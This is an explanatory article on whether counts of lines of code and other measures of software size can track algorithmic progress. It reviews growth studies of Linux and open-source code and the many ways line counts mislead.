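# Measures of software growth and whether they track algorithmic progress

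## Why would anyone measure progress in algorithms by the size of software?

The size of software is the amount of code in a program or a collection of programs, usually stated in lines. Managers have counted lines since the 1960s to compare programmers and to estimate what a project will cost. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a computer reach the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. Measuring it takes careful experiments, while counting lines is easy, so people have sometimes hoped that line counts could serve as an indirect measure of it. AI forecasters are particularly interested in whether this works, because they want to know how fast methods improve, apart from how fast chips do.

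### The wish for a Moore's law of software

The obvious model for this hope is Moore's law. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors a manufacturer could put on a chip would double every year. He never called this a law (IEEE Spectrum, 2003), and he later lengthened the doubling time to two years. For computer users, the benefit was faster machines. *Spending Moore's Dividend*, a Microsoft Research report (Larus, 2008), puts the growth in processor performance at 40 to 50% a year over three decades.

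Software lacked a measure of exponential improvement like those for hardware. ZDNet's *The Moore's Law of open source* (2010) found such improvement in chips, magnetic and optical storage, and radios, with software as the one exception. When Amit Deshpande and Dirk Riehle of SAP Research showed that the total amount of open source code was growing exponentially, the article treated this as the missing law. The substitution is strange because the hardware had become better, whereas the study showed that there was more software.

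Still, the idea has a precedent in Moore's law, which counts the transistors on a chip. That count tracked performance for decades because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper. The question is whether anything similar ties lines of code to performance.

Plenty of observers thought that if software size was related to algorithmic progress at all, the relation was inverse. In *One Half a Manifesto*, a 2000 essay on the website Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software becomes slower and more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, until it has used up the gain. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and machine translation had improved. His main example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. It took about an hour around 1990, but ten years later he had to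 let it run overnight, even though his machine was better in every respect.

Lanier offered several causes. Many algorithms scale badly, so a problem twice as large takes much more than twice as long. Parts of a computer improve at different rates, and the slow parts hold up the rest. In his example, disks had improved faster than the connections to them. He also called software brittle, meaning that it breaks before it bends, so large programs accumulate old code and programmers spend more and more effort making the pieces fit. Programmers under time pressure also have little reason to make the work easier for those who come after them.

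Lanier's indexing anecdote can't separate worse software from a bigger job, because it doesn't hold the task fixed. The second laptop had a much larger disk and presumably many more files on it. If the job had grown a hundredfold and the running time eightfold, the machine and program together would have done over twelve times as much work per hour, even though the owner waited longer.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former technology chief of Microsoft, also observed that software expands as hardware improves, but he was more optimistic than Lanier. *Software*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, lists his four laws: software is a gas that expands to fill its container, hardware speed limits its growth, that growth is why people buy new hardware, and people will always find new algorithms and new uses. Myhrvold thought this growth funded Moore's law, while Lanier thought it used up the gains.

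Lanier cared about this because of AI. He asked whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because of human error, and he held that if the predictions of Ray Kurzweil and others about superhuman machines were at all credible, no question mattered more to the future of mankind. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that software would not have to become dramatically more complex, and so more brittle, to emulate the human brain. The dispute over where software was heading continued elsewhere, with no agreed way to measure the trend. When a contributor to an AI-forecasting mailing list contrasted relentless progress in hardware with software that seemed "more of the same", Leitl (2002), in *Singularity and AIs*, agreed that software was a bottleneck but denied that benchmark results followed Moore's law either.

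Participants on the mailing list of FRIAM, an applied complexity group, discussed how to find a measure of algorithmic progress. The exchange probably took place in or before September 2006, since a higher-numbered message in the archive answers a mail of 14 September that year. One participant dismissed line counts as crude, citing a rewrite of EcoLab that had shortened the code while adding functions. Carlos Gershenson then asked whether the length of manuals and other documentation might work instead, since it reflects what a program can do. A third participant disliked that idea because some programmers hate writing manuals, and suggested choosing tasks and comparing the speed, functionality and cost with which software handles them.

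This last suggestion is close to how researchers now measure algorithmic progress directly. But a comparison on a fixed task can't measure progress that lets people do something nobody could do before. The same participant partly recognized this limit, remarking that many people cared more about being able to plug a video camera into a PC than about Excel opening 60% faster.

### Programs, algorithms and lines

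An algorithm is a finite series of steps that turns an input into a result. A program is text in a programming language that makes a computer carry out one or more algorithms, and it usually includes a lot of other code, such as code for menus and error messages. A program's length can change greatly without changing the algorithm it carries out, and vice versa.

A physical line is any line in a source file, including comments and blank lines. A source line (SLOC) is a line that is neither blank nor only a comment. *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code*, also on Coding Horror, shows the difference with a two-line snippet. The first line is a comment asking how many lines of code this is, and the second is a loop that prints "hello" a hundred times. The snippet has two physical lines but only one source line. It also has two statements, the loop and the print statement inside it.

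A package is a larger unit than a line of code, and bundles a program's code, data and metadata for distribution and installation. Documentation length is the number of pages, words or documented functions in a program's manuals or specification.

Sorting a list shows how far size and algorithmic progress can come apart. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each back past the larger ones until it is in place. If the list starts in random order, each new item passes about half of those already in place, which comes to roughly n²/4 comparisons for n items. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and then merges the two. There are about log₂ n levels of halving with at most n comparisons on each, so it needs roughly n log₂ n. For a million items:

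- Insertion sort: (1,000,000)² / 4 = 250,000,000,000 comparisons
- Merge sort: 1,000,000 × 19.9 ≈ 20,000,000 comparisons
- Ratio: about 12,500

At a hundred million comparisons a second, the insertion sort program takes about 42 minutes and the merge sort program takes a fifth of a second. In a language such as Python, insertion sort needs about eight lines and merge sort about fifteen, so switching from one to the other would add about seven lines to a line count.

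Processors improving at the 40 to 50% a year that Larus reports would need between 23 and 28 years to deliver the same factor of 12,500. This arithmetic also explains Lanier's complaint about algorithms that scale badly. Doubling the length of a list quadruples the work of insertion sort, so a user who doubles both the machine's speed and the list's length waits twice as long.

### Growth rates and doubling times

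Writers on software growth state their results sometimes as a yearly rate and sometimes as a doubling time, and one needs to convert between them. The compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is the constant yearly factor that would take a quantity from its first to its last measured value. If S₀ is the first value, S the last, and r the number of years between them, then

CAGR = (S/S₀)^(1/r)

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(CAGR)

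A program that grows from 100,000 to 800,000 source lines in 12 years grows eightfold, or 18.9% a year, since 8^(1/12) = 1.189. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.189 = 0.693 / 0.173 = 4.0 years, which matches three doublings in 12 years.

These formulas can put several proposed "laws" on the same scale, including two about software. Proebsting's law, which *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) quotes, holds that advances in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, double computing power every 18 years. *Yannis's Law* holds that programmers' productivity doubles every six years.

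| Quantity | Source | CAGR | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, as Moore predicted in 1965 | IEEE Spectrum | 2.00 | 1 year |
| Processor performance | Larus | 1.40 to 1.50 | 2.1 to 1.7 years |
| Programmer productivity | *Yannis's Law* | 1.12 | 6 years |
| Computing power gained from compilers | *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* | 1.04 | 18 years |

The last two rows deserve little weight. The originator of Yannis's law proposed it by analogy, and saw Proebsting's law as more a provocation than a prediction. But the case for Yannis's law sensibly starts with a fixed task, an indexing program that the computer scientist David Parnas described in 1972. If programmers' productivity doubled every six years, a job that took a forty-hour week in 1972 would have taken a little over an hour in 2003. Timing programmers could test that claim, but it wouldn't show how much computation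 the finished program needs.

A CAGR uses only the first and last values, so it can make any kind of growth look exponential. A program that starts at 100,000 lines and gains 50,000 every year grows by 50% in its first year and by 9% in its tenth. The CAGR over those ten years matches neither rate, and extrapolating it would greatly overestimate the program's future size.

### Size as output and size as input

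Some people use code size as a proxy for output, meaning what the work achieved, while others use it as a proxy for input, meaning how much work went in.

*Growth of code complexity* (2009) is an example of the output use. The post covers the climate-modelling software of the Hadley Centre, a British research institute, where the number of lines of code grew almost linearly over fifteen years. It cites other studies in which lines of code were a good proxy for functionality, and treats this growth as evidence of steady growth in functionality. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish algorithmic progress, because a program may do many more things without doing any of them with less computation. Israeli and Feitelson, who studied 810 versions of the Linux kernel, suggested another measure of functionality, the number of system calls, which are the requests that other programs can make of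 the kernel.

Software size is better established as a measure of input, meaning the effort a project takes. In *Measuring aircraft by weight*, brooksmoses argues that, for a given type of project and a given team, effort is roughly proportional to the number of lines to be written. This is a limited defense of the practice against the old joke that measuring a programming project by its lines is like measuring an aircraft project by the weight of the plane. According to *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code*, the software engineering author Steve McConnell recommends starting an estimate with lines of code. Size data also had an early use in planning. In *A model of large program development* (1976), Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman extrapolated the growth of a large program and got figures that conflicted with the project's own plans.

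Confusing the two targets distorts AI forecasting. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress enough to overcome diminishing returns. The answer depends on how much extra progress a given increase in research effort produces, so an analyst needs separate measures of effort and progress. If the analyst uses lines of code for both, progress will appear to rise at exactly the same rate as effort, with no diminishing returns, because the two series are the same numbers.

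### What a valid proxy needs

In a Usenet post, Johnson (1989) wrote that we really need to measure the ideas in software, "though nobody knows how to do that". People therefore use a proxy, which can mislead even if the counting is perfect. In the lecture slides *Software Metrics*, Nierstrasz distinguishes reliability (getting consistent results) from validity (measuring the intended thing). Line counts are very reliable once everyone agrees on what a line is, but their validity is in doubt, and there are three tests for it.

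A valid proxy changes when the thing it measures changes. In the sorting example, software size fails this test badly as a measure of output, since a 12,500-fold gain shows up as seven lines. It can also fail as a measure of input, when months of research change only a handful of lines.

A measure also has to stay the same when the thing it measures hasn't changed. *A New Suite of Metrics for Object-Oriented Software* compares two code samples that accomplish the same task, one in six physical lines and one in a single line. Rewriting the first as the second would cut the line count by five-sixths without changing what the program does. Line counts are also a poor measure of programmers' effort when tools generate code, because the tools add lines with almost no human work.

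Finally, the proxy has to keep the same relation to its target over time. This is difficult because programmers change languages over the years, and a hundred lines of Perl probably accomplish a lot more than a hundred lines of C. *Algorithm complexity and implementation LOC* (2026) finds program size more believable as a proxy for the complexity of problems within one narrow application domain, and the same restriction seems right for other targets.

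Even if software size and algorithmic progress both increase, size may not be a good measure of progress, because quantities with a common cause can rise together for years without any of them being a good measure of another. Belady and Lehman, for example, expected code, documentation and demand for computing resources all to increase as a program grows, and attributed all three to the variety of what the program has to handle.

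The third test matters most for measuring growth rates. A count that always overstates its target by a factor of two still gives the correct CAGR, because the factor cancels, but a factor that drifts over time distorts the CAGR. Suppose code grows by 21% a year, while programmers use 5% more lines each year to provide the same functionality. Functionality then grows by a factor of 1.21/1.05 = 1.152, or about 15% a year. It doubles every 4.9 years, while the line count doubles every 3.6.

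## How fast has the amount of code grown?

A program under active development typically grows by about a fifth a year, according to *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software* (Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten, 2016). The study measured 404 million lines of code, about 358 million from open source projects and 46 million from nine closed products. It found a median compound annual growth rate of 1.21 ± 0.01 and concluded that software doubles every 42 months. Both figures need some care, because the paper's tables don't always agree with its text.

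### Counting two thousand projects

Software projects keep their code in version control systems, which store every past state of every file. Hatton and colleagues copied these archives and used them to reconstruct each project at twelve evenly spaced dates a year, about 465,000 snapshots in all. In each snapshot, they counted the physical lines in every file with a source code suffix, such as .c or .java. They left out documentation, images and compiled libraries. They also left out text formats such as XML, because tools generate many of those files. Where an early jump in line count showed that a project had imported older code from elsewhere, Hatton and colleagues moved its start date past the import so that it wouldn't count as growth.

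They then inspected a plot of each project and saw bursts, retreats and oscillations. No single type of curve described all the projects, so they chose the CAGR, which investors use to state a fund's yearly return even though its price varies from month to month. They also liked that it averages out some of the effect of refactoring (rewriting code to improve its structure without changing what it does), which can shrink a program considerably.

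They analyzed 2,118 of the 7,465 projects they collected. (Their introduction gives 1,218, apparently by mistake.) According to their table, the 72% of projects they discarded includes 4,452 with no code, although they write that the figure excludes empty projects. Of the 3,013 projects that did have code, they dropped 894, or 30%: 555 because they had less than a year of history and 339 because their growth was too erratic to count as continuous development.

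They also state a minimum size of 50,000 lines, but they can't have applied it, because their table lists no project as dropped for being small and the median project in the final sample has 19,910 lines. This probably has little effect on the result, since they found no relation between a project's size and its growth rate.

Removing the erratic projects matters more. The slowest project left in the sample grew by 0.016% a year, so the median of 1.21 describes only projects that grew. If all 339 erratic projects grew more slowly than the median, including them would lower it to roughly 1.17, based on the published quartiles.

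The ± 0.01 is the statistical uncertainty of the median, which is small because the sample is large. Growth rates varied widely among projects. A quarter grew by less than 8% a year and a quarter by more than 47%, so doubling times for the middle half ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 years. Hatton and colleagues overlook this spread when they write that very few projects had a CAGR much outside 1.20 to 1.22. They also tell managers that planning for 30% yearly growth over a couple of years is unlikely to be realistic, although more than a quarter of their projects grew faster than that over their whole recorded history.

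The reported doubling time of 42 months is also slightly too short. A CAGR of 1.21 gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln 1.21 = 3.64 years, or 43.6 months. Doubling in 42 months requires a CAGR of 1.22, the top of the reported interval.

"Long-term" also overstates the period covered, since half of the projects had no more than four and a half years of history. A significance test found no significant difference between the growth rates of the nine closed products and those of the open source projects, but nine products are too few to show that the rates are equal, as the paper more or less acknowledges.

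### Series that span decades

For longer periods, Hatton and colleagues gathered sixteen series from earlier publications. Their CAGRs range from 1.07 for BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, to 1.65 for the early years of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The doubling times below are calculated from the CAGRs.

| Software | Period | Lines at start | Lines at end | CAGR | Doubling time |
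|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 1960–2013 | 1,000 | 5,700,000 | 1.18 | 4.2 years |
| Robotic space missions | 1975–2005 | 5,000 | 550,000 | 1.17 | 4.4 years |
| Mars rovers (Jet Propulsion Laboratory) | 1982–2010 | 10,000 | 3,600,000 | 1.23 | 3.3 years |
| Crewed space missions | 1968–1989 | 9,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.28 | 2.8 years |
| Linux kernel | 1994–2008 | 100,000 | 4,900,000 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
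| Linux kernel | 1994–1999 | 170,000 | 2,100,000 | 1.65 | 1.4 years |

The aircraft and space rows compare successive products, such as the F-4 fighter of 1960 and the F-35, or the Viking probes and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, rather than following one program as it grows. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of products and dates. The crewed series runs from Apollo to the International Space Station, which is listed under 1989. Using 1998, when the station's first module reached orbit, lowers the CAGR from 1.28 to 1.19. The two Linux rows begin in the same year with different sizes because only one count includes comments and blank lines.

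The aircraft figures are also among the few that give some indication of what the extra lines achieved. Software provided 8% of the functions available to the pilot of an F-4 in 1960 and 80% for the pilot of an F-22 in 2000. Over the same period, the code grew from 1,000 lines to 2.5 million, so the share of functions grew tenfold while the number of lines grew 2,500-fold. The comparison slightly understates what the code achieved, since a share can't exceed 100% and the functions surely became more demanding.

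Only early Linux more than doubled every two years, the rate of Moore's law, and its data cover just five years. Hatton and colleagues calculated that a 1,000-line program from 1965 that doubled every two years would have reached about 20 billion lines by the time they wrote. At 21% a year, it would have reached about 14 million lines after half a century.

### Lehman's laws and the Linux dispute

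One of the three authors followed a company's product whose CAGR fell from 1.25 in the early years to 1.06 after ten. Its key engineers were spending more and more of their time on repairs. Meir Lehman, whose work with Belady on planning came up earlier, had a general theory that covers such cases. Between 1974 and 1996 he formulated eight laws for what he called E-type programs, which are part of the world they serve and have to change along with it. Israeli and Feitelson give the full wording. In short:

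1. Continuing change: a program in use must keep adapting, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
2. Increasing complexity: changes make a program more complex and harder to change, unless someone works to reduce the complexity.
3. Self-regulation: feedback regulates a program's evolution, balancing the demand for change against what its maintainers can do.
4. Conservation of organizational stability: the maintainers' work rate tends to stay constant.
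5. Conservation of familiarity: developers and users have to keep up with the program, which limits how much it can grow at a time.
6. Continuing growth: a program must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied.
7. Declining quality: a program that doesn't adapt to its changing surroundings will seem to get worse.
8. Feedback system: the whole process is a feedback system with many levels, loops and participants.

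The sixth law predicts that programs grow, and the second suggests that growing gets harder. Turski, who analyzed Lehman's data, turned this into a formula. Each release adds an amount equal to a constant effort E divided by the square of the program's current size S, because the number of possible interactions among the parts rises with the square of their number:

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + E/Sₙ²

Under this rule, size grows roughly as the cube root of the number of releases. A program that took 20 releases to reach its present size would need about 160 in total to reach twice that size.

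The commercial systems that Lehman studied grew linearly or more slowly. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, expected the same of Linux, or worse, since volunteers wrote it without much central planning. They measured 96 versions of the kernel from March 1994 to January 2000 and found the opposite. A quadratic curve fitted the main line of development almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), where Y is the number of source lines and X the number of days since version 1.0:

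Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

On this curve, the kernel gained about 250 lines a day at first and about 1,150 a day by January 2000. Growth was faster than linear but not exponential, because the yearly growth rate fell from about 100% to 27%. *Growth, evolution, and structural change in open source software* (Godfrey and Tu, 2001) nevertheless describes Linux as growing at a "geometric rate", which would mean a constant percentage each year.

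Godfrey and Tu point to device drivers, the code that operates particular hardware, to explain why complexity didn't slow Linux's growth. Drivers made up more than 60% of the kernel, and they hardly depend on one another. The thousandth driver is therefore not much harder to add than the hundredth, and most of the interactions in Turski's formula never arise. Old drivers also stay in the source code in case somebody still needs them. A given compiled kernel is likely to use only 15 to 50% of the source files.

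Later studies found differently shaped growth curves. Israeli and Feitelson report that Izurieta and Bieman found linear growth in both Linux and FreeBSD, another open source operating system, whereas Koch found that a quadratic curve generally fitted 8,621 projects better than a straight line. The results differ from Lehman's partly because he counted modules from one release to the next, while most of the open source studies counted lines over time, and releases don't come at regular intervals.

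In their own data, Israeli and Feitelson found faster-than-linear growth up to version 2.5 and closer to linear growth in version 2.6, the series that began in December 2003. Some of the jumps came from adding subsystems developed elsewhere, such as the sound code in version 2.5.5. Israeli and Feitelson saw no evidence that complexity was slowing the kernel's growth. The average function became simpler over time, though mainly because programmers added many small ones.

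Data over a longer period show fairly clearly that Linux has grown faster than linearly. Godfrey and Tu's counts imply a gain of about 350,000 physical lines a year in the 1990s. According to *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), the kernel then grew from 2 million lines in 2001 to more than 9 million in 2011, or about 700,000 a year. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reported 40,063,856 lines in early 2025, double the 2015 count, for a gain of about 2 million a year. These counts don't all follow the same rule, but differences in counting are very unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold rise in the yearly gain. Percentage growth, however, has dropped from an average of 65% a year between 1994 and 1999 to about 7%.

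These are net gains. *The Sense of Logging in the Linux Kernel* (2022) reports that developers added 837,732 lines and removed 253,255 in version 5.3 alone. Like Linux, the BSD operating systems, which include FreeBSD, have grown continuously, and *Is Kernel Code Different From Non-Kernel Code?* (2022) finds similar yearly growth rates for all of them except NetBSD.

The kernel's measured size depends on the counting tool. OSTechNix ran four tools on the same copy of version 7.2, from 2026, and got totals from 40.4 million to 43.2 million lines, partly because the tools recognize different file types. That difference is larger than the kernel's growth in a year. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) credits its figure to the tool cloc, but cloc gave the lowest total in the OSTechNix test, so the figure probably came from a different count or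 different settings. *Analysis and Visualization of the Linux Kernel's Software Evolution* (Hansen, Damerau and colleagues, 2026) says "more than 40 million", which all four totals support.

From version 1.0 to version 7.2, the Linux kernel had a CAGR of about 1.19, or 19% growth a year. This is close to the median Hatton and colleagues reported, but the match is mostly a coincidence, because Linux's growth rate started much higher and only passed through 19% as it fell.

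### The total stock of public code

The total amount of code can grow faster than the typical program, because people also start new programs. Deshpande and Riehle's 2008 study, which ZDNet took for the missing Moore's law, added up the source lines of the 5,122 most popular open source projects, judged by web links, from 1995 to 2006. The total fitted an exponential curve. The selection method probably contributed to this fit, because it would miss projects that were popular in the 1990s but had since faded, making the early totals too low.

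Dorner, Capraro and colleagues also object, in *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, that R², which the earlier study used to judge the fit, isn't a suitable measure for non-linear models. In 2021 they repeated the measurement on 172,833 projects, using data up to the end of 2020 from Open Hub, a website that tracks open source projects. Deshpande and Riehle had used the same site under its old name, Ohloh.

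One study found that the number of lines of code and comments programmers added each month grew exponentially until 2009, peaked at 184 million in April 2013 and then declined. By the end of 2020, it was back at its 2005 level. The number of commits (sets of changes that a programmer submits together) and the number of contributors both peaked in March 2013.

When additions fall, the total amount of code still grows, only more slowly, as long as programmers add more lines than they delete. But additions at the 2005 level would rule out continued exponential growth.

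But the fall may not be real. Dorner and colleagues, who were surprised by it, suggest that volunteers may have become scarcer, that open source may have reached saturation, or that Open Hub may not be representative. The last explanation seems to deserve the most weight, since Open Hub had activity data for fewer than half of the 355,111 projects it listed. The number of new projects in its records also drops sharply in 2011, for no reason the researchers could find, and they suspect that newer and smaller projects are under-represented. Commits and contributors fall along with lines of code, but all three measures come from the same records, so a gap in coverage would lower them all. The researchers checked five projects by hand and found no significant errors, which is reassuring about the projects Open Hub covers but doesn't show what is missing.

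Their outlier filter may have made things worse. Some filter was reasonable, since one contributor to one project had apparently made 453,380 commits in a month. But they excluded every value more than three standard deviations from the mean, which for lines meant anything above 553,097 per project per month. This removed 13 billion of 34.5 billion lines and affected large projects such as Linux, OpenStack and Kubernetes. A project that grows past the threshold drops out of the count just when it is contributing most. If work shifted toward large projects after 2013, the filter could have made growth look like decline.

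Software Heritage, another archive, which aims to collect and preserve all public source code, shows no such fall, at least up to 2018. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) studied its contents as of February 2018, almost 4 billion distinct files. The archive stores identical files only once, and the study dated each file by the earliest commit that contained it, so it counted only contents that nobody had published before.

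Before 1999 the numbers are small and irregular. After the hosting site SourceForge opened that year, the output of new files grew very regularly for almost two decades. It grew in proportion to e^(0.37t), with t in years, which is 45% a year or a doubling every 22 months. New commits grew in proportion to e^(0.27t), which is 31% a year or a doubling about every 30 months.

Dorner and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference between the two archives. The more plausible one is that the archives cover different kinds of code. Software Heritage takes in everything public, including example code and personal websites, while Open Hub includes only collaborative projects with an open source license. Collaborative open source may have slowed down while the rest of public code kept growing. The other explanation, duplication, is less plausible because the count already excludes exact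 copies.

Software Heritage counts a file as new even if only one character has changed. A programmer who edits a 1,000-line file ten times adds ten files to the count and perhaps ten lines to the program. The 45% therefore reflects activity more than size. Some of it comes from larger commits, since the average number of new files per commit doubled about every seven years.

Old code is also more likely to have been lost, which makes growth look faster than it was. The Shape of Code's *Long term growth of programming language use* (2025), a blog post that reanalyzes Software Heritage data, finds that the number of source files grew 31% a year over 52 years and attributes part of this growth to lost code. Programmers wrote millions of lines of Cobol and Fortran between 1960 and 1985, and very little of that code is public. If 99% of the earliest files have disappeared and all of the latest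 survive, the true growth rate would be about 20% a year.

All of these counts show code growing, but the rate also depends on when one looks. Another post on The Shape of Code fits an S-shaped curve to the GNU C library, a basic component of most Linux systems, over 21 years. The curve levels off at 1.14 million lines:

thousands of lines = 1143 / (1 + e^((3652 − days)/935))

On this curve, the library grows by 38% a year for its first ten years and 7% a year for the next ten. An analyst who wants a single growth rate for software can find evidence for almost any figure in that range. Over a decade, code would double at Linux's recent growth rate, grow almost sevenfold at the median rate reported by Hatton and colleagues, and grow fortyfold at the rate at which new files entered Software Heritage.

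## What does a line count get wrong?

The growth rates in the previous section range from 7% to 45% a year, and all of them come from counting text. But one program can be several times longer than another that does exactly the same thing, and a program can gain abilities while it shrinks. Several of these errors have also changed in size over the years, so they distort growth rates too.

### One program at several lengths

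Parnas's indexing program, the fixed task behind *Yannis's Law*, is short enough to write out in full. He called it KWIC, for "key word in context". It reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by moving words one at a time from the front to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The title "red brick house" becomes "brick house red", "house red brick" and "red brick house", so a reader can look it up under any of its words. In Python, a programmer might write:

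```python
# Print every rotation of every line, in alphabetical order.

import sys

shifts = []
for line in sys.stdin:
    words = line.split()
    for i in range(len(words)):
        rotated = words[i:] + words[:i]
        shifts.append(" ".join(rotated))

shifts.sort()

for shift in shifts:
    print(shift)
```

Another programmer might prefer:

```python
import sys
rows = [line.split() for line in sys.stdin]
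for s in sorted(" ".join(r[i:] + r[:i]) for r in rows for i in range(len(r))): print(s)
```

The two programs print the same thing and do almost the same computation. Both use Python's built-in sort. Writing a merge sort by hand would add about fifteen lines, and counting Python's own sorting code would add more than a thousand lines of C.

| Version | What the analyst counts | Lines |
|---|---|---|
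| Short | Physical or source lines | 3 |
| Long | Source lines | 10 |
| Long | Physical lines | 15 |
| Long, with a hand-written merge sort | Source lines | about 25 |
| Long, with Python's sorting code | Source lines | more than 1,000 |

The 25-line version is probably the slowest, because Python's built-in sort is a refined merge sort written in a faster language. *Average lines added/deleted by commits across languages*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, notes that programs written by different developers for the same task in the same language also vary a lot in length.

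### What counts as a line

Analysts have to decide whether to count comments, blank lines, header files (which hold shared definitions) and lines containing only a bracket. Alpernas, Feldman and Peleg (2020), in *The Wonderful Wizard of LoC*, argue that the only well-defined line count is the crude one that includes everything. Researchers each measure their own software differently, so counts in different papers aren't comparable, and in extreme cases they can differ by an order of magnitude. Researchers also cite high counts to show that a problem was hard and low counts to show that their solution was easy.

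A program's physical line count is typically less than twice its source line count. One small project on Open Hub has 3,061 physical lines and 1,673 source lines, a ratio of 1.83. This difference doesn't distort a growth rate if the analyst counts the same kind of line throughout. But comparing a source line count from one publication with a physical line count from another published ten years later would overstate growth by about 6% a year.

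Mistakes about file types can be much worse. Open Hub reports 290,634 source lines for another project and classifies 273,245 of them as DCL, an old command language, and only 5,679 as Python. The supposed DCL code has no comments or blank lines, so it almost certainly consists of data files whose names end in .com, as those of DCL scripts do. Without them, the project has 17,389 lines, about a seventeenth of the reported size.

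People can also change a count on purpose. Some vendors of code-checking tools charge by the line, and The Shape of Code points out that a customer could halve the bill by joining adjacent lines. Crude joining leaves patterns that the vendor might notice, but a customer who chose carefully which lines to join could avoid most of them.

### Programming languages

A language that provides more ready-made operations needs fewer lines for the same job. This effect is hard to measure because many developers would have to write the same programs in many languages. The Shape of Code's post instead uses data from about 3.2 million commits to 585 projects in ten languages. After adjusting for project size, it reports that an average PHP commit adds 2.5 times as many lines as a C commit, and a Ruby commit adds 0.3 times as many.

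Much of that eightfold gap between PHP and Ruby comes from a few very large commits. Without commits of 10,000 lines or more, the figures become 1.7 and 0.7, a ratio of about 2.4. Language and project size together explain only around 5% of the variation. Commits are also an imperfect stand-in for programs, since some developers submit every small change and others wait until they have finished.

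Programmers' moves from one language to another matter more for growth rates. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) covers the source code of 456 pieces of malware (malicious software) from 1975 to 2016. Early virus writers mostly used assembly language, which takes roughly one line per machine instruction, and later ones turned to C, C++ and many others. Source lines per sample grew by about 11% a year. The paper corrects for language by dividing each line count by a published average of the lines needed per unit of functionality in that language. The corrected measure grew by 13% a year.

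If those averages are right, line counts understated the growth of malware's functionality by about two percentage points a year. (Calleja and colleagues also describe the growth in lines as nearly tenfold per decade, but 11% a year comes to less than threefold.)

### Copied and generated code

Copying a thousand lines adds as much to a count as writing them. In the malware samples, Calleja and colleagues found shared passages of a few lines to several thousand, including routines for killing antivirus programs and plain lists of passwords. A total across all the samples counts these passages every time they appear.

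Copying can also distort comparisons between groups of projects. *A Dual Model of Open Source License Growth* (Hofmann, Riehle and colleagues, 2014) compares projects under restrictive licenses, which require changed versions to carry the same license, with projects under permissive ones. The paper acknowledges that its data don't account for copying, and that restrictive projects can take code from permissive ones but not the other way round. This one-way copying may have helped restrictive projects appear to grow faster until about 2001, but it can't explain why permissive projects appeared to grow faster afterwards, since it inflates the line counts of restrictive projects.

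Generated code inflates counts even more. Open Hub gives one project 5,804,408 source lines, but 5,221,362 of these are PostScript, a language for describing pages to a printer that people rarely write by hand. The project has fewer than 200,000 lines in ordinary programming languages such as Pascal and C++, so the total is about thirty times too high as a measure of what its programmers wrote.

A larger example is AMD's graphics driver in the Linux kernel, which has more than 5.9 million lines, or around 15% of the kernel's 40 million. Most of these lines are in header files that AMD generates from its hardware descriptions. They give names and numbers for the chips' registers, the storage locations through which software controls a chip, and for the fields within each register. These lists are useful, but they contain no algorithms.

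The driver entered the kernel in 2015 and accounts for more than a quarter of the roughly 20 million lines Linux has gained since. Without it, the kernel would have grown by about 5.5% a year over that decade instead of 7%. A filter based on file types, like the one Hatton and colleagues used, can't distinguish a generated C header from one a person wrote.

A line count includes generated code only if somebody stores it with the rest of the source. If a tool regenerates the code at each build, the count leaves it out, so automation makes the program look smaller.

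### Support for old and unusual hardware

Much of the code in a large program handles hardware and file formats that a given user doesn't need. Godfrey and Tu estimate that a compiled Linux kernel uses only 15 to 50% of the source files. If those files are about average in length, the full count includes two to seven times as many lines as one machine runs.

Whether this is an error depends on what the line count is meant to measure. A kernel that runs on ten thousand devices is more capable than one that runs on ten, and adding that support took work. But a laptop user who needs only ten of the drivers gains nothing from the other 9,990, and none of them reduces the computation that any task needs. The distortion tends to grow, because maintainers add drivers every year and usually keep the old ones.

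### Libraries

A library is a collection of code that other programs can call. A project's line count normally includes the call but not the library, so it leaves out most of the code that runs. In the KWIC program, the sorting takes one line in the project and more than a thousand outside it. If the developers copied the library into their repository, the line count would grow by the length of the library, but the program wouldn't do anything new.

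According to The Shape of Code, until about the early 1990s programmers had almost no libraries to choose from other than those that came with their systems, and different teams wrote programs with much the same functions more or less from scratch. Programmers today can download a library for most common jobs. A project whose line count grew by 20% a year while its developers relied more and more on outside code would therefore have grown faster in function than in lines, other things being equal. Across all software, sharing libraries also reduces double counting, since a thousand programs can use one copy of a sorting routine that a thousand teams might once have written separately.

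### Less code, more function

Careful counting could, in principle, correct most of the errors described so far. An analyst could remove copies and generated files, use one definition of a line and include library code. Redesign is harder to correct for, because a better design can make a program do more while reducing the code that people need to write.

EcoLab, the example from the FRIAM mailing list, is a system for building simulations in which many individual agents, such as animals, interact. The participant who mentioned it said that EcoLab 4 had half as many lines as EcoLab 3 and that functionality had increased "maybe tenfold", but warned that this was subjective. If those figures are taken literally, each line provided twenty times as much functionality on average. A line count would show a 50% decline, which would be misleading even if functionality had only stayed the same.

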